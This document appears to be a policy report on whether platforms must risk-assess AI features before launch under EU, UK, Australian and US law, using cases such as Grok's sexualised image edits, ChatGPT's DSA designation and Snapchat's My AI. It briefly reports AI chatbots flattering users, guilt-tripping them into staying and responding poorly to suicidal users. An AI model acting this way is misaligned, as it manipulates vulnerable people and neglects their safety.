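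By early December 2026, more than ten months after opening the case, the Commission had not made a final decision. It can impose temporary measures if X doesn't make meaningful changes, and it can fine X or accept binding promises from it, as it did from TikTok. In July the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its duties on transparency and researchers' access to data, but that plan is part of the separate case that led to the €120 million fine.

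The delay partly defeats the purpose of a duty that applies before launch. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission can't enforce the law over child abuse images, which are clearly illegal, it will struggle even more with disinformation and addictive design. She also notes pressure from the US government to enforce the DSA less. The Commission needs time to build a case that will survive in court, but it could decide separately, and much sooner, whether X had carried out the required assessment.

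### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service subject to these duties. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

ChatGPT qualified because it can search the web. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it also answers many questions without searching.

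Lawyers and journalists disagree about whether ChatGPT's designation under the DSA covers ordinary conversation. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, says the DSA should apply when a user asks for a list of local election candidates, but may not apply when the user then discusses with ChatGPT whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

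Their reading makes more practical sense, because the same model writes answers with and without a web search, and a user may not notice when it has searched. It would also cover some of the most serious known risks. The flattering GPT-4o update, for example, caused harm in conversation, and a law that covered only search might not have required OpenAI to assess it. But the Commission sometimes applies the law to only part of an app, as when it designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service.

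The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead. Stan argues this might have helped OpenAI avoid liability, because it would have suggested that ChatGPT's answers were somebody else's content, even though OpenAI's own model generates them.

OpenAI will soon have to decide which updates are likely to have a critical impact. Before the designation, MLex reported that being designated might significantly slow the release of new models in ChatGPT. An assessment before launch is meant to cause some delay. As with changes to a recommender system, OpenAI could reserve full assessments for the largest updates, such as new models, new abilities like memory, and changes to how it rewards a model in training.

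### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act applies to companies of any size, so it also covers small companion apps that the Commission hasn't designated under the DSA. It bans a few practices, requires companies to disclose some uses of AI, and imposes strict checks on systems it classifies as "high-risk".

Two of the original bans, in force since February 2025, could apply to platform features. A company may not offer AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, if significant harm is reasonably likely. A companion chatbot that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye is manipulative, but one extra minute of chat is unlikely to count as significant harm. A regulator would have a better case against an app that pressured a depressed teenager in this way every night for months.

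The ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable safety measures against such images. The second category matters more for platforms, because Grok's image editor was a general tool and X could truthfully say that nudification was not its purpose. Regulators still have to decide which measures are "reasonable", and the restrictions X later put on Grok are a good starting point.

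Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the DSA against X. The new ban reaches further because it also applies to the many small nudification apps with far fewer than 45 million users. Her criticism is fair in X's case, since the DSA already required an assessment and safeguards.

The AI Act's main transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbots must make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. Makers of generative tools must mark their output so that software can detect it, though tools already on the market in August had until 2 December to add the marks. Companies that publish deepfakes must disclose them, but people who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from this duty. A student who posts a fake video of a teacher therefore doesn't have to label it, but the tool that made it should have added a hidden mark.

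### Why most features escape the high-risk class

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the AI Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs an outside check. It can also be high-risk because its intended use is on a list of sensitive areas, which includes recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing and migration.

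A sticker maker, a search summary and a companion chatbot fit neither description. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to add the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to the list, but the final law left them out. The list mostly covers decisions that organisations make about people, such as whether to hire them, and leaves out companion chatbots, even if talking to one for three hours a night harms someone more than a rejected job application would.

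| Feature | Assessment before launch under the DSA | Main duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Image editor on a designated social network | Yes, if a critical impact is likely | Mark the output; take reasonable measures against sexual deepfakes |
| Companion chatbot in a small app | No | Disclose that it is AI; avoid harmful manipulation |
| Video feed on a designated platform | Yes, if a change is likely to have a critical impact | Avoid harmful manipulation |
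| Tool that ranks job applicants on a designated platform | Yes, if a critical impact is likely | Conformity assessment from December 2027 |

The EU postponed the high-risk rules for systems on the list, including the job tool, from August 2026 to December 2027. Even then, most listed systems will be assessed by their own makers, so high-risk classification is less of an obstacle to release than the word "conformity" suggests.

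The small companion app is the most worrying case in the table. Replika and Character.AI did worse than most general-purpose chatbots when Liao and colleagues simulated conversations with suicidal users. But an app with a few million European users has no duty under Article 34, and the AI Act doesn't require it to test how its chatbot responds to a user in danger. The new Product Liability Directive may let users sue after they are injured.

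The AI Act also puts duties on the companies that make general-purpose models. They must document each model, and the makers of the most powerful ones must test them for systemic risks and report serious incidents. If a designated platform builds such a model into its service, the DSA's risk rules already cover that service. Under the AI Act's preamble, regulators should therefore presume that the corresponding duties have been met, unless the model creates significant risks that the DSA doesn't cover.

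This avoids making a company repeat work, but it depends on the company having already done that work. If a platform leaves its chatbot out of its DSA reports, nobody has assessed the chatbot under that law, and regulators should not presume anything about it. The Commission can take that view because the preamble guides how courts read the act but doesn't create binding rules.

### How well do platforms assess their AI features?

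Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that companies wrote much more about generative AI in their 2026 risk reports than in those from 2025. Most had treated it as an emerging threat in 2025, but companies now discuss it in connection with every kind of harm.

Much of that discussion is about AI that other people use. AliExpress described how generative AI makes fake reviews harder to detect. TikTok reported that AI had made illegal content easier to create. X acknowledged that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" easier to produce. But it mostly treated this as a risk from images made elsewhere, even though it is under investigation over images that its own chatbot made and posted.

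Google did better by adding the risks that people will turn to AI when thinking about suicide or self-harm and that they will form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Both can arise from a feature that works as intended, without an outside attacker. A useful report would also include test results, pass marks and what Google changed as a result.

The figures companies do publish can be hard to interpret. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that nobody can tell whether this was all the AI-generated video on TikTok or a small part of it. TikTok would have labelled nearly all such videos if there were 80 million, but only about one in ten if there were 800 million.

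Some ratings are also hard to believe. Vergnolle found that in one of its reports, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls good enough. Isola made a similar criticism of how TikTok scored the risk of repetitive videos.

The European Commission has begun to challenge inadequate assessments as well as missing ones. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, it objected that Meta had not properly assessed scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, including AI-generated ones that impersonate public figures. It found that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports. Meta can still reply, but the case gives other companies a reason to check whether their safeguards worked before reusing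 the previous year's text.

Auditors have sometimes been tougher than critics might expect. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age checks, arguing that they would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub was still able to keep its policy, which shows how little an auditor can do alone.

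Platforms have some reasonable defences. The DSA lets them remove confidential information and details that could help attackers from the published versions, so the Commission may have seen more than the public has. The law also sets no standard format or required measurements, so a company can fairly object if critics expect figures it was never asked to provide. Companies also dispute the Commission's judgements, and TikTok has promised to challenge the findings on its addictive design "through every means available".

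A company may have good reason not to publish the prompts that got past its filters, but that doesn't justify leaving out the number of tests or the failure rate. ECNL, a European civil society group, argues in *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* (2026) that good assessments would let outsiders analyse the risks independently. In its second report on systemic risks, the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, describes the risk rules as a key safeguard for children. Parents will find that claim hard to judge while the published reports contain so few results.

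Outside researchers may be able to fill some of the gaps, because the DSA lets approved researchers request data from designated services. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. From January 2027, researchers will be able to make similar requests about ChatGPT.

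## What must platforms assess before launch in Britain and Australia?

In Britain, any online service regulated under the Online Safety Act, however few users it has, must assess the risks of a significant change before making it. Australia asks for something similar through expectations, codes and standards, which vary by type of service. Neither country requires a platform to get permission before it launches an AI feature. The British duty also has a large gap. It mostly covers what users share with each other and what search engines find, so it may not apply to a private conversation with a chatbot.

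### Britain's duty to assess changes first

The opening section of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lists the act's aims, which include making services "safe by design" and protecting children more strongly than adults. Companies' duties come in later sections. Section 9 requires a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks from illegal content before "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation". Section 11 adds a matching duty for services that children are likely to use, covering legal content that can harm them, such as pornography and posts that promote suicide or eating disorders.

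Suppose a messaging app wants to let people use an AI image maker in a group chat. Under section 9, the company must consider who uses the app, how quickly a picture could spread through its groups and whether somebody could use the tool to commit a crime. It must also consider how its safeguards and business model raise or lower the risk. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the act, sorts the most serious offences into 18 kinds, and the company must rate the risk of each one separately. For an image maker, the most important are likely to be child sexual abuse and intimate image abuse.

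In its *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026), Ofcom expects companies to consider unintended uses as well as intended ones, so they can't ignore foreseeable misuse even if their terms forbid it. If Ofcom finds that an assessment was missing or inadequate, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The rules are oddly lenient towards new services. According to Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act*, a company has three months after launching a service to complete its first assessment. An established social network that adds AI characters must assess them before release, but a start-up can launch a new app with the same characters before assessing them. The delay may be allowed because a new service has no complaints or user data to study. But a popular app can gain millions of users in three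 months, and early users need as much protection as later ones.

### What counts as a significant change?

Ofcom's guidance, updated in June 2026, treats a change as significant if it is reasonably likely to have a significant impact on the risk to users. That sounds like a lower threshold than the "critical impact" that triggers an assessment in the European Union, and Ofcom's examples confirm that it is. A change is very likely to count if it materially affects children or another vulnerable group, affects a large share of users, or weakens a safeguard the company adopted after its last assessment. Adding a new function, such as livestreaming or direct messages, also counts, but very minor or routine changes don't.

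Whether a change requires a new assessment also depends on the size of the service. According to Ofcom, even a fairly small change can be significant on a large service, whereas a small service might have to change much more. For example, moving the report button on Instagram could require a new assessment.

Ofcom is unusually specific about recommender systems. It lists four changes that are likely to be significant:

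- introducing a new recommender, such as one that suggests friends
- adding a new machine-learning model to an existing recommender
- changing the recommender's overall goals, for instance to maximise viewing time
- any change that tests on the platform suggest could significantly affect the risk from illegal content.

This list would cover a decision to start ranking a teenager's videos by how long she watches them. It is less clear whether it covers a small increase in the weight a feed already gives to viewing time, or retraining the same model on newer data, though either could change what she sees. The fourth trigger could cover such changes, but only if the company runs the tests, and by then some users may already have the new version.

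The list has less on AI features other than recommenders, but the general questions apply to them too. Replacing the model behind an image editor could change what people can make with it, which could affect what Ofcom calls the "ability or incentives of bad actors". Ignoring that change because the interface looked the same would be hard to defend.

The assessment has to cover the effects of the proposed change, so it may be narrower than a review of the whole service. But Ofcom warns that one change can affect other parts of the service. For example, if an app adds an image generator, its moderators may receive thousands of generated pictures and fall behind on reviewing other content.

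### How good does the assessment have to be?

Ofcom says every company should consider "core" evidence, which includes users' complaints and other relevant information the company already holds. If that isn't enough for an accurate assessment, the company should add "enhanced" evidence, which includes results of product testing and advice from independent experts.

This order makes sense for a service that has run for years, but it suits a new AI feature badly because users can't have complained about it before launch. The company would usually need test results to assess the feature accurately, so Ofcom could say that it expects them for generative features.

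The guidance sets no failure rate that would block a launch, but it notes that a small rate can still mean a lot of harm. In one of Ofcom's invented examples, a video platform has about 10 million monthly British users, and only 0.01% of views are of hateful videos that break its rules. The company still rates itself high risk for hate because so many people see the videos. If each user watched 100 videos a month, 0.01% would be 100,000 views a month.

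Ofcom normally expects a service, such as a social network with an image tool, to rate itself high risk for child abuse images if people can generate, upload or share pictures on it and it has many of the listed risk factors. These include child users, group messages and encryption. To rate itself low risk despite those factors, the service would generally need effective systems that review every image and video generated on it. A company can still launch with a high rating, which mainly determines the safeguards it should adopt.

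Companies keep these assessments, and most don't have to send them to Ofcom. But services that Ofcom places in Category 1 or 2A, which include the biggest social networks and search engines, must give it a copy as soon as reasonably practicable and publish a summary of the findings. Ofcom can also demand records from other services. In April 2026 it asked 30 companies for more than 70 assessments covering 43 services, according to its *Enforcement programme to monitor if services are meeting their children's risk assessment* (2025). The companies had until the end of July to reply, which is reasonable for an annual review but too slow when a feature is already hurting people.

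The law firm Wiggin reports that Ofcom has also told platforms to put "safety by design front and centre of their operating models" when they prepare their second year of assessments.

### Which AI features does the act cover?

Ofcom first set out its position on generative AI in November 2024, after hearing about the death of Megan Garcia's son, an American teenager who was attached to a chatbot, and about chatbots that imitated two dead British girls, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) explains that the Online Safety Act applies in three main situations: when people can share a chatbot's output or their own chatbots with other users, when a tool searches more than one website or database, and when a tool can generate pornography. Services in the last group must use highly effective age checks to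 keep children out.

The act therefore depends heavily on how a feature works. The table applies Ofcom's explanations to some common designs.

| AI feature | Position under the Online Safety Act |
|---|---|
| Image editor that publishes its pictures in a thread | Covered, because other users see them |
| Chatbot that several people use together in a group chat | Covered |
| Character that one user creates and others can talk to | Covered |
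| AI summary of results from several websites | Covered as part of a search service |
| Messaging app's own chatbot, replying in private without searching | The app is covered, but the replies generally aren't |
| Separate companion app with no search, sharing or pornography | Not covered |

The fifth row matters most for AI features inside larger services. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) states that a chatbot is covered if it is part of a regulated service. But in a February update, Ofcom (2026) added that not everything the chatbot generates is covered. The main duties apply to content that users share with each other or find through search. *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, also questions whether the output of a platform's own chatbot is regulated content.

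A messaging app that adds a private chatbot may therefore have to assess what happens when users forward the chatbot's replies, but not what it tells a lonely fourteen-year-old in private. A careful company would assess both, but the act gives it a clear legal reason to assess only the first, even though the known harms from chatbots have mostly come from private conversations.

The act also covers only certain kinds of harm. An AI summary that gives a dangerously wrong dose of medicine is usually neither illegal nor on the list of content harmful to children, so a search engine could comply with the act while doing little to check its summaries for accuracy.

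### Closing the chatbot gap

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers authorise tests for abuse images, also lets them extend the Online Safety Act to more chatbots. They can amend it to deal with "illegal AI-generated content" and the use of "AI services", according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. The minister Sarah Jones told MPs in April that general-purpose chatbots such as Grok would have to remove illegal intimate images proactively or face action from Ofcom, in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

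Baroness Kidron, a peer who campaigns for children's safety online, had criticised the plan a month earlier. In the Lords stage of Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), she said the power was very broad but had little substance, since it didn't define a chatbot and dealt only with illegal material. She also pointed out that a family harmed by a chatbot has nowhere to turn, because Ofcom has no duty to handle individual complaints and the police don't treat a chatbot as a person who can be a suspect.

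Her most serious point is about illegal material. Encouraging suicide is a crime, so extending the act would cover a chatbot that did so. But a chatbot that tells a thirteen-year-old she is its girlfriend, or makes her feel guilty about logging off, may not produce anything illegal. Extending the illegal content duties wouldn't address such behaviour, though ministers could act against it under other laws.

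By contrast, Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, worries about complicating an act he already considers too prescriptive, because he thinks chatbots would probably need tailored rules. But the act's current test is already complicated, since adding web search to a chatbot can bring it under the law without changing how dangerous its private advice is.

On 8 December 2026 the government began consulting on how to use the power. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) acknowledges that two chatbots posing a similar risk can now have different protections. The consultation asks which services the rules should cover and what those services should have to do. It also includes image, video and audio generators and AI tools that act on a user's behalf. Once the new rules apply, companies will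 have to assess how likely their services are to generate illegal material and reduce that risk.

The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Those regulations should require an assessment before launch. If ministers copied the existing timetable for new services, a new chatbot could be available to the public for three months before its maker had to finish the assessment.

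### Snapchat's My AI

Britain's best-known case about assessing a chatbot before launch came under data protection law. This law applies to private conversations because the company processes what people type. Under the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation, a company must complete a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment must describe what the company will do with the data, why this is necessary, what could go wrong and how the company will reduce the risks.

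Snap, which owns Snapchat, launched the chatbot My AI for paying subscribers in February 2023 and opened it to all users that April. My AI used OpenAI's technology and soon had several million users in Britain, some of them aged 13 to 17. Snap had assessed the data protection risks before the launch.

The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap on 6 October 2023. His provisional view was that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks of the new technology, particularly to children. A final notice could have made Snap stop using people's data for My AI, which in practice would have meant withdrawing it in Britain until Snap had assessed the risks better. The preliminary notice did not require this, and My AI stayed available while Snap had the chance to reply before any final decision.

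Snap had already revised its assessment more than once. In November 2023 it produced a version that examined the risks more thoroughly, and the Commissioner's office accepted that this one complied with the law. The office closed its investigation in May 2024 without a final notice or a fine. It called the case a "warning shot" to companies working with generative AI, which it said must assess and reduce the risks before bringing a product to market.

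The case showed that the regulator will examine the quality of an assessment as well as whether one exists. It also showed that adding an assistant to an app children already use requires careful study of how it could affect them, even if the company sees it as just another feature. But because the regulator issued no final notice, the case produced no binding decision that Snap's earlier assessments had broken the law, and no precise standard for other companies to meet.

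The outcome may also have taught companies that they have little reason to delay a popular feature while they improve its assessment. About nine months passed between My AI's launch and the assessment that satisfied the regulator, and Snap kept the chatbot and the users it had gained. A modest fine for the late assessment would have given the warning more force, even if the chatbot had been left running.

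Data protection assessments are also a limited test of safety. They cover harm from the use of personal data, which can include using what a child says in confidence for advertising. They don't directly measure how often a chatbot gives bad advice about self-harm, although a thorough assessment might address it.

### Ofcom's investigation of Grok

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, while Grok was still publishing sexualised pictures of real people, and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) lists the questions under investigation, including whether X carried out suitable and sufficient risk assessments and did enough to prevent and remove illegal images.

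In February, Ofcom announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, because of the gap in the act. If the same model made the same picture on X and on the separate service, Ofcom could pursue the case only where X's users shared it. Ofcom was still considering whether the Grok service had broken the rules on age checks for pornography. On the day of Ofcom's announcement, the Information Commissioner's Office opened its own investigation of X and xAI, since data protection law applies to both the development and use of Grok.

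Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that Ofcom then planned to use its own accounts and devices in February and March to study how X and Grok behaved. Such an audit is valuable because it doesn't rely on what the company reports. But it could only show what Grok did after X had added restrictions, and judging the risk assessment depends mainly on what X knew and wrote down before December.

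During its investigation, Ofcom found that in certain circumstances accounts without a verified age could see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X fixed this at once. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including how it handles reports and complaints. It set aside the questions about children's risk assessments and safety without deciding whether X had broken those duties, and said it might return to them if it received new information.

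Narrowing the case should help Ofcom finish it sooner, which has some value nine months after it began, but it also means Ofcom may never decide whether X properly assessed what Grok could show to children. Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision by its October update, which promised more news later in the year. If it does make provisional findings, X can respond to them before any fine.

### Meta and the disappearing photos

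Ofcom's clearest case about assessing a feature before launch concerns Instants, which Instagram launched in May 2026 to let people send photos that disappear after one viewing. The case doesn't involve AI. On 6 October, Ofcom began to investigate whether Meta had properly assessed the risks from illegal content and the risks to children before the launch (Ofcom, *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties*, 2026). According to Fox's *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act* (2026), this was Ofcom's first investigation of Meta under the act.

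Instagram's Instants feature sends a photo as soon as the user takes it, and although there is an undo button, many people accidentally shared pictures they had taken only to try it out, according to The News International's *UK regulator probes Meta over child safety risks in Instagram's 'Instants' feature* (2026). George Lusty, Ofcom's enforcement director, said that "significant changes to platforms must be risk assessed before they're launched".

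Meta says it assessed the risks. According to Free Press Journal's *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk Checks*, the company told reporters that Instants blocks screenshots and forwarding and has no public feed, and that it had briefed Ofcom several times before the launch. If Meta did assess the risks, the dispute will be over whether the assessment was good enough, as it was with Snapchat. A decision could show companies planning AI features what "suitable and sufficient" means for a single new function.

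The briefings also show that in Britain a company can describe a feature to Ofcom before launch, release it and then face an investigation five months later. Meta was not asking for approval, and Ofcom had no general power to refuse it. Meta can fairly say that it was open with the regulator, but a meeting about a feature does not replace a written assessment, and treating it as one would encourage companies to hold more meetings.

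Campaigners had wanted Ofcom to examine Meta's assessments much earlier. In September 2025 the Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a charity named after Molly Russell, asked it to investigate. The charity argued that a suitable assessment would have identified risks that Meta was by then "rushing to close", and criticised Ofcom for relying on its supervisory relationship with large firms. Meta has reportedly appealed against Ofcom's decision to put Instagram and WhatsApp in Category 1. If it won, it would no longer have to send Ofcom a copy of each risk assessment automatically.

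### Ofcom's request for faster powers

Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies or advertisers to stop dealing with a service, or internet providers to block it in Britain. Ofcom says the legal bar for blocking is high, and it is reluctant to use the power routinely because of the effect on free expression. Blocking all of X because of one badly designed editing tool would be drastic.

Even a temporary court order is hard for Ofcom to get. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee on Ofcom's behalf, Griffiths (2026) explains that Ofcom must show that the company is probably breaking the law, which in practice takes about as much evidence as a full order. Griffiths suggests that urgency, a risk of serious harm and grounds to suspect a breach should be enough.

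It also proposes a new power to let Ofcom order a company to act in an urgent case, before its investigation ends and without going to court first. This would suit AI features much better than blocking a website. In January, for example, Ofcom might have ordered X to switch off Grok's editing of other people's photos in Britain while it investigated. X's main service would have stayed available, and Ofcom could have reversed a mistake fairly easily.

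Griffiths accepts that such a power would need limits and safeguards. A sensible version would apply only to the feature that caused the problem, require Ofcom to publish its reasons, and expire after a few weeks unless a court renewed it. Without such limits, a regulator under political pressure could use a temporary order to remove a lawful tool because it was unpopular.

The letter also gives a reason not to rely on fines alone. By 6 October Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 companies under the act, totalling more than £7 million. Only two companies had paid, and their fines came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most of the companies were small and based overseas, and Ofcom expects larger firms with assets in Britain to pay. Non-payment could still be a serious problem with companion apps, since a small developer with no British office could ignore a fine and keep its chatbot running.

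### Australia's expectations

Australia, where eSafety developed its version of safety by design, has several overlapping sets of rules. The broadest is the Basic Online Safety Expectations, which the government sets for social networks, messaging services and many other apps and websites. Since May 2024, these have specifically covered generative AI and recommender systems. A service that offers generative AI should consider users' safety when designing, building and maintaining the feature, and take reasonable steps to minimise its use for unlawful or harmful material. A similar expectation applies to recommender systems.

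The steps suggested under Australia's expectations include assessing the risks, reducing them before and after release, and detecting prompts that would generate harmful material. Unlike the British duty, these expectations have no exception for private chats with a chatbot. They can also cover harmful material that isn't illegal.

They are also weaker because eSafety can't fine a company for failing to meet them. It can require a company to report on what it has done, publish the results, and fine the company if it doesn't answer properly. In 2023, it fined X A$610,500 for failing to fully answer questions about child sexual abuse material. In October 2025, it sent notices to four companies that make companion chatbots, including Character.AI's maker, asking how they protected children. The answers can reveal that a company never assessed a feature, but usually only after people have started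 using it.

### Australia's codes and standards

The industry codes and standards made under Australia's Online Safety Act are enforceable, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Companies draft the codes, and eSafety registers them if they give enough protection. If a draft doesn't, eSafety can write a standard itself.

It did so for a broad group of websites and apps that includes some generative AI services. That standard has applied since December 2024 and deals mainly with the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist propaganda. It generally requires a risk assessment before a new service starts or an existing one makes a material change, but some types of service are instead assigned a fixed category with set duties. For instance, before a material change, a generative AI service in the high-impact category must work out which safety features would best reduce the risk,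 and then build them in.

For new services, the Australian standard is stricter than the British act because it requires the risk assessment before launch, while the act allows up to three months afterwards. It is also closer to safety by design, since companies must choose safeguards as well as rate dangers. But it doesn't cover AI features on social networks such as X, which have their own code, and its focus on extreme material leaves out many harms, including emotional dependence on a chatbot.

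Newer codes address some of those harms. From 9 March 2026, they required AI services, among others, to limit children's access to sexually explicit content, violent material and themes of self-harm and suicide, as the eSafety Commissioner announced in *eSafety raises concerns about misuse of Grok to generate sexualised content*. The codes also apply to companion chatbots, including those that talk to one person at a time. A service whose chatbot can hold sexual conversations may have to check that the user is an adult.

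Australia has therefore already closed part of the regulatory gap that Britain is consulting on. But its codes focus on what a chatbot says, so a friendly, non-sexual companion that uses guilt to keep a child talking might comply with them.

### Grok and the proposed duty of care

In January 2026, eSafety said reports about Grok being used to make sexualised or exploitative images had risen from almost none to several within a couple of weeks. It wrote to X to ask what safeguards the company had against this misuse and how it was complying with the codes and standards. eSafety also said it would order the removal of images that met the legal threshold.

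eSafety received several reports, a tiny number compared with the millions of images that researchers estimated. Most people shown in the images probably never reported them, and some may not have known the images existed. Complaints are therefore an unreliable way to find a faulty feature, which is why eSafety also asked X about its safeguards. It had previously required X to report on its handling of child sexual exploitation, including Grok's role, so the company had plenty of notice of the regulator's interest.

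eSafety has had more visible success against tools made for abuse. After it took enforcement action in 2025, some of the most widely used "nudify" services withdrew from Australia. A general image editor is harder to deal with because it also has many legitimate uses, and the regulator has to show which safeguard was missing.

The Australian government's proposed digital duty of care would focus less on individual pictures and more on how companies run their services. Companies would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The government announced in November 2024 that it would legislate for the duty, and consulted on the details a year later. An independent review of Australia's online safety law recommended a duty of this kind, with regular risk assessments by the largest services and penalties of up to 5% of global turnover or A$50 million, whichever was greater.

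A general duty would apply to harms that no code yet covers, which helps with AI features because new uses appear quickly. It could also leave companies unsure what to do before a launch. Parliament could reduce that uncertainty by specifying that reasonable steps include a written assessment before any significant new feature, and by letting eSafety request the assessment on the day of release.

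### What triggers an assessment, who sees it and what can stop a launch

| | Britain: Online Safety Act | Britain: data protection law | Australia: codes and standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment | A significant change to a regulated service | A use of personal data likely to create a high risk | Depends on the service; often a new service or a material change |
| Who sees it | Ofcom on request; the largest services send a copy and publish a summary | The Information Commissioner on request, or before launch if a high risk remains | eSafety on request |
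| What can stop the feature | A court order against a service in serious, continuing breach | An order from the Commissioner to stop using the data | Enforcement by eSafety; in extreme cases, a court order to stop the service |

The requirement in the middle column comes closest to a check before launch. If a company's own data protection assessment finds a high risk that it can't reduce, it must consult the Information Commissioner before it starts, and the Commissioner can tell it not to go ahead. But a company that rates the remaining risk as medium doesn't have to consult, so the team that wants to launch has a good deal of influence over whether the regulator reviews the plans first.

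In both countries, a regulator usually discovers that an assessment is missing or poor only after the feature has reached the public. It could find out much sooner if companies had to file the assessment on launch day. This wouldn't require anyone to approve the feature, and it would add little work, since the company should already have finished the document. The European Commission's quick action over TikTok Lite's missing assessment suggests that a filing requirement would help.

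## What must platforms assess before launch in the United States?

No general federal law requires an American platform to assess an AI feature before releasing it. From July 2027, California will require an assessment of chatbots that can act as companions if the company lets children use them. The main federal check on other AI features is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which usually acts after release.

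### Washington's voluntary approach

Most federal laws that affect AI features each deal with a single harm. One requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data online from children under 13. Another, the 2025 Take It Down Act, requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Neither requires a company to test an AI feature, such as an image editor, before launching it.

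Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026. The White House has preferred voluntary agreements. An executive order in June lets AI companies give national security agencies early access to the models best at hacking. The order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026).

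On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with leaders of companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and have a committee of directors read the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord leaves open whether these steps should become law. That day, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

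Trump called the accord "morally binding", so ignoring it would break no law. It covers a company's controls in general, and a company could follow it without studying how a particular chatbot treats a thirteen-year-old. It may have one indirect legal effect, because the FTC can pursue a company that falsely tells the public it follows the accord.

Federal politicians have also tried to limit what the states can do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. By November, Republicans were seeking support for a similar measure, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A draft bill from June 2026 would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal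 AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). It is right about the president, since an executive order can't cancel a state law, but an agency can override one where Congress has given it the power. California's rules for children also look less likely than most to be overridden, because Trump's order proposed a national law that would leave state child safety protections in place. The June draft is harder to interpret. Adam's Law regulates chatbots offered to the public, but a company that has to make its chatbot less flattering may need to change how it develops the model.

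### How California arrived at Adam's Law

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and did not require anyone to assess a chatbot before release. It requires a chatbot to disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person might think it human, and requires companies to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. According to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, a company that knew a user was a minor also had to disclose that the chatbot was AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

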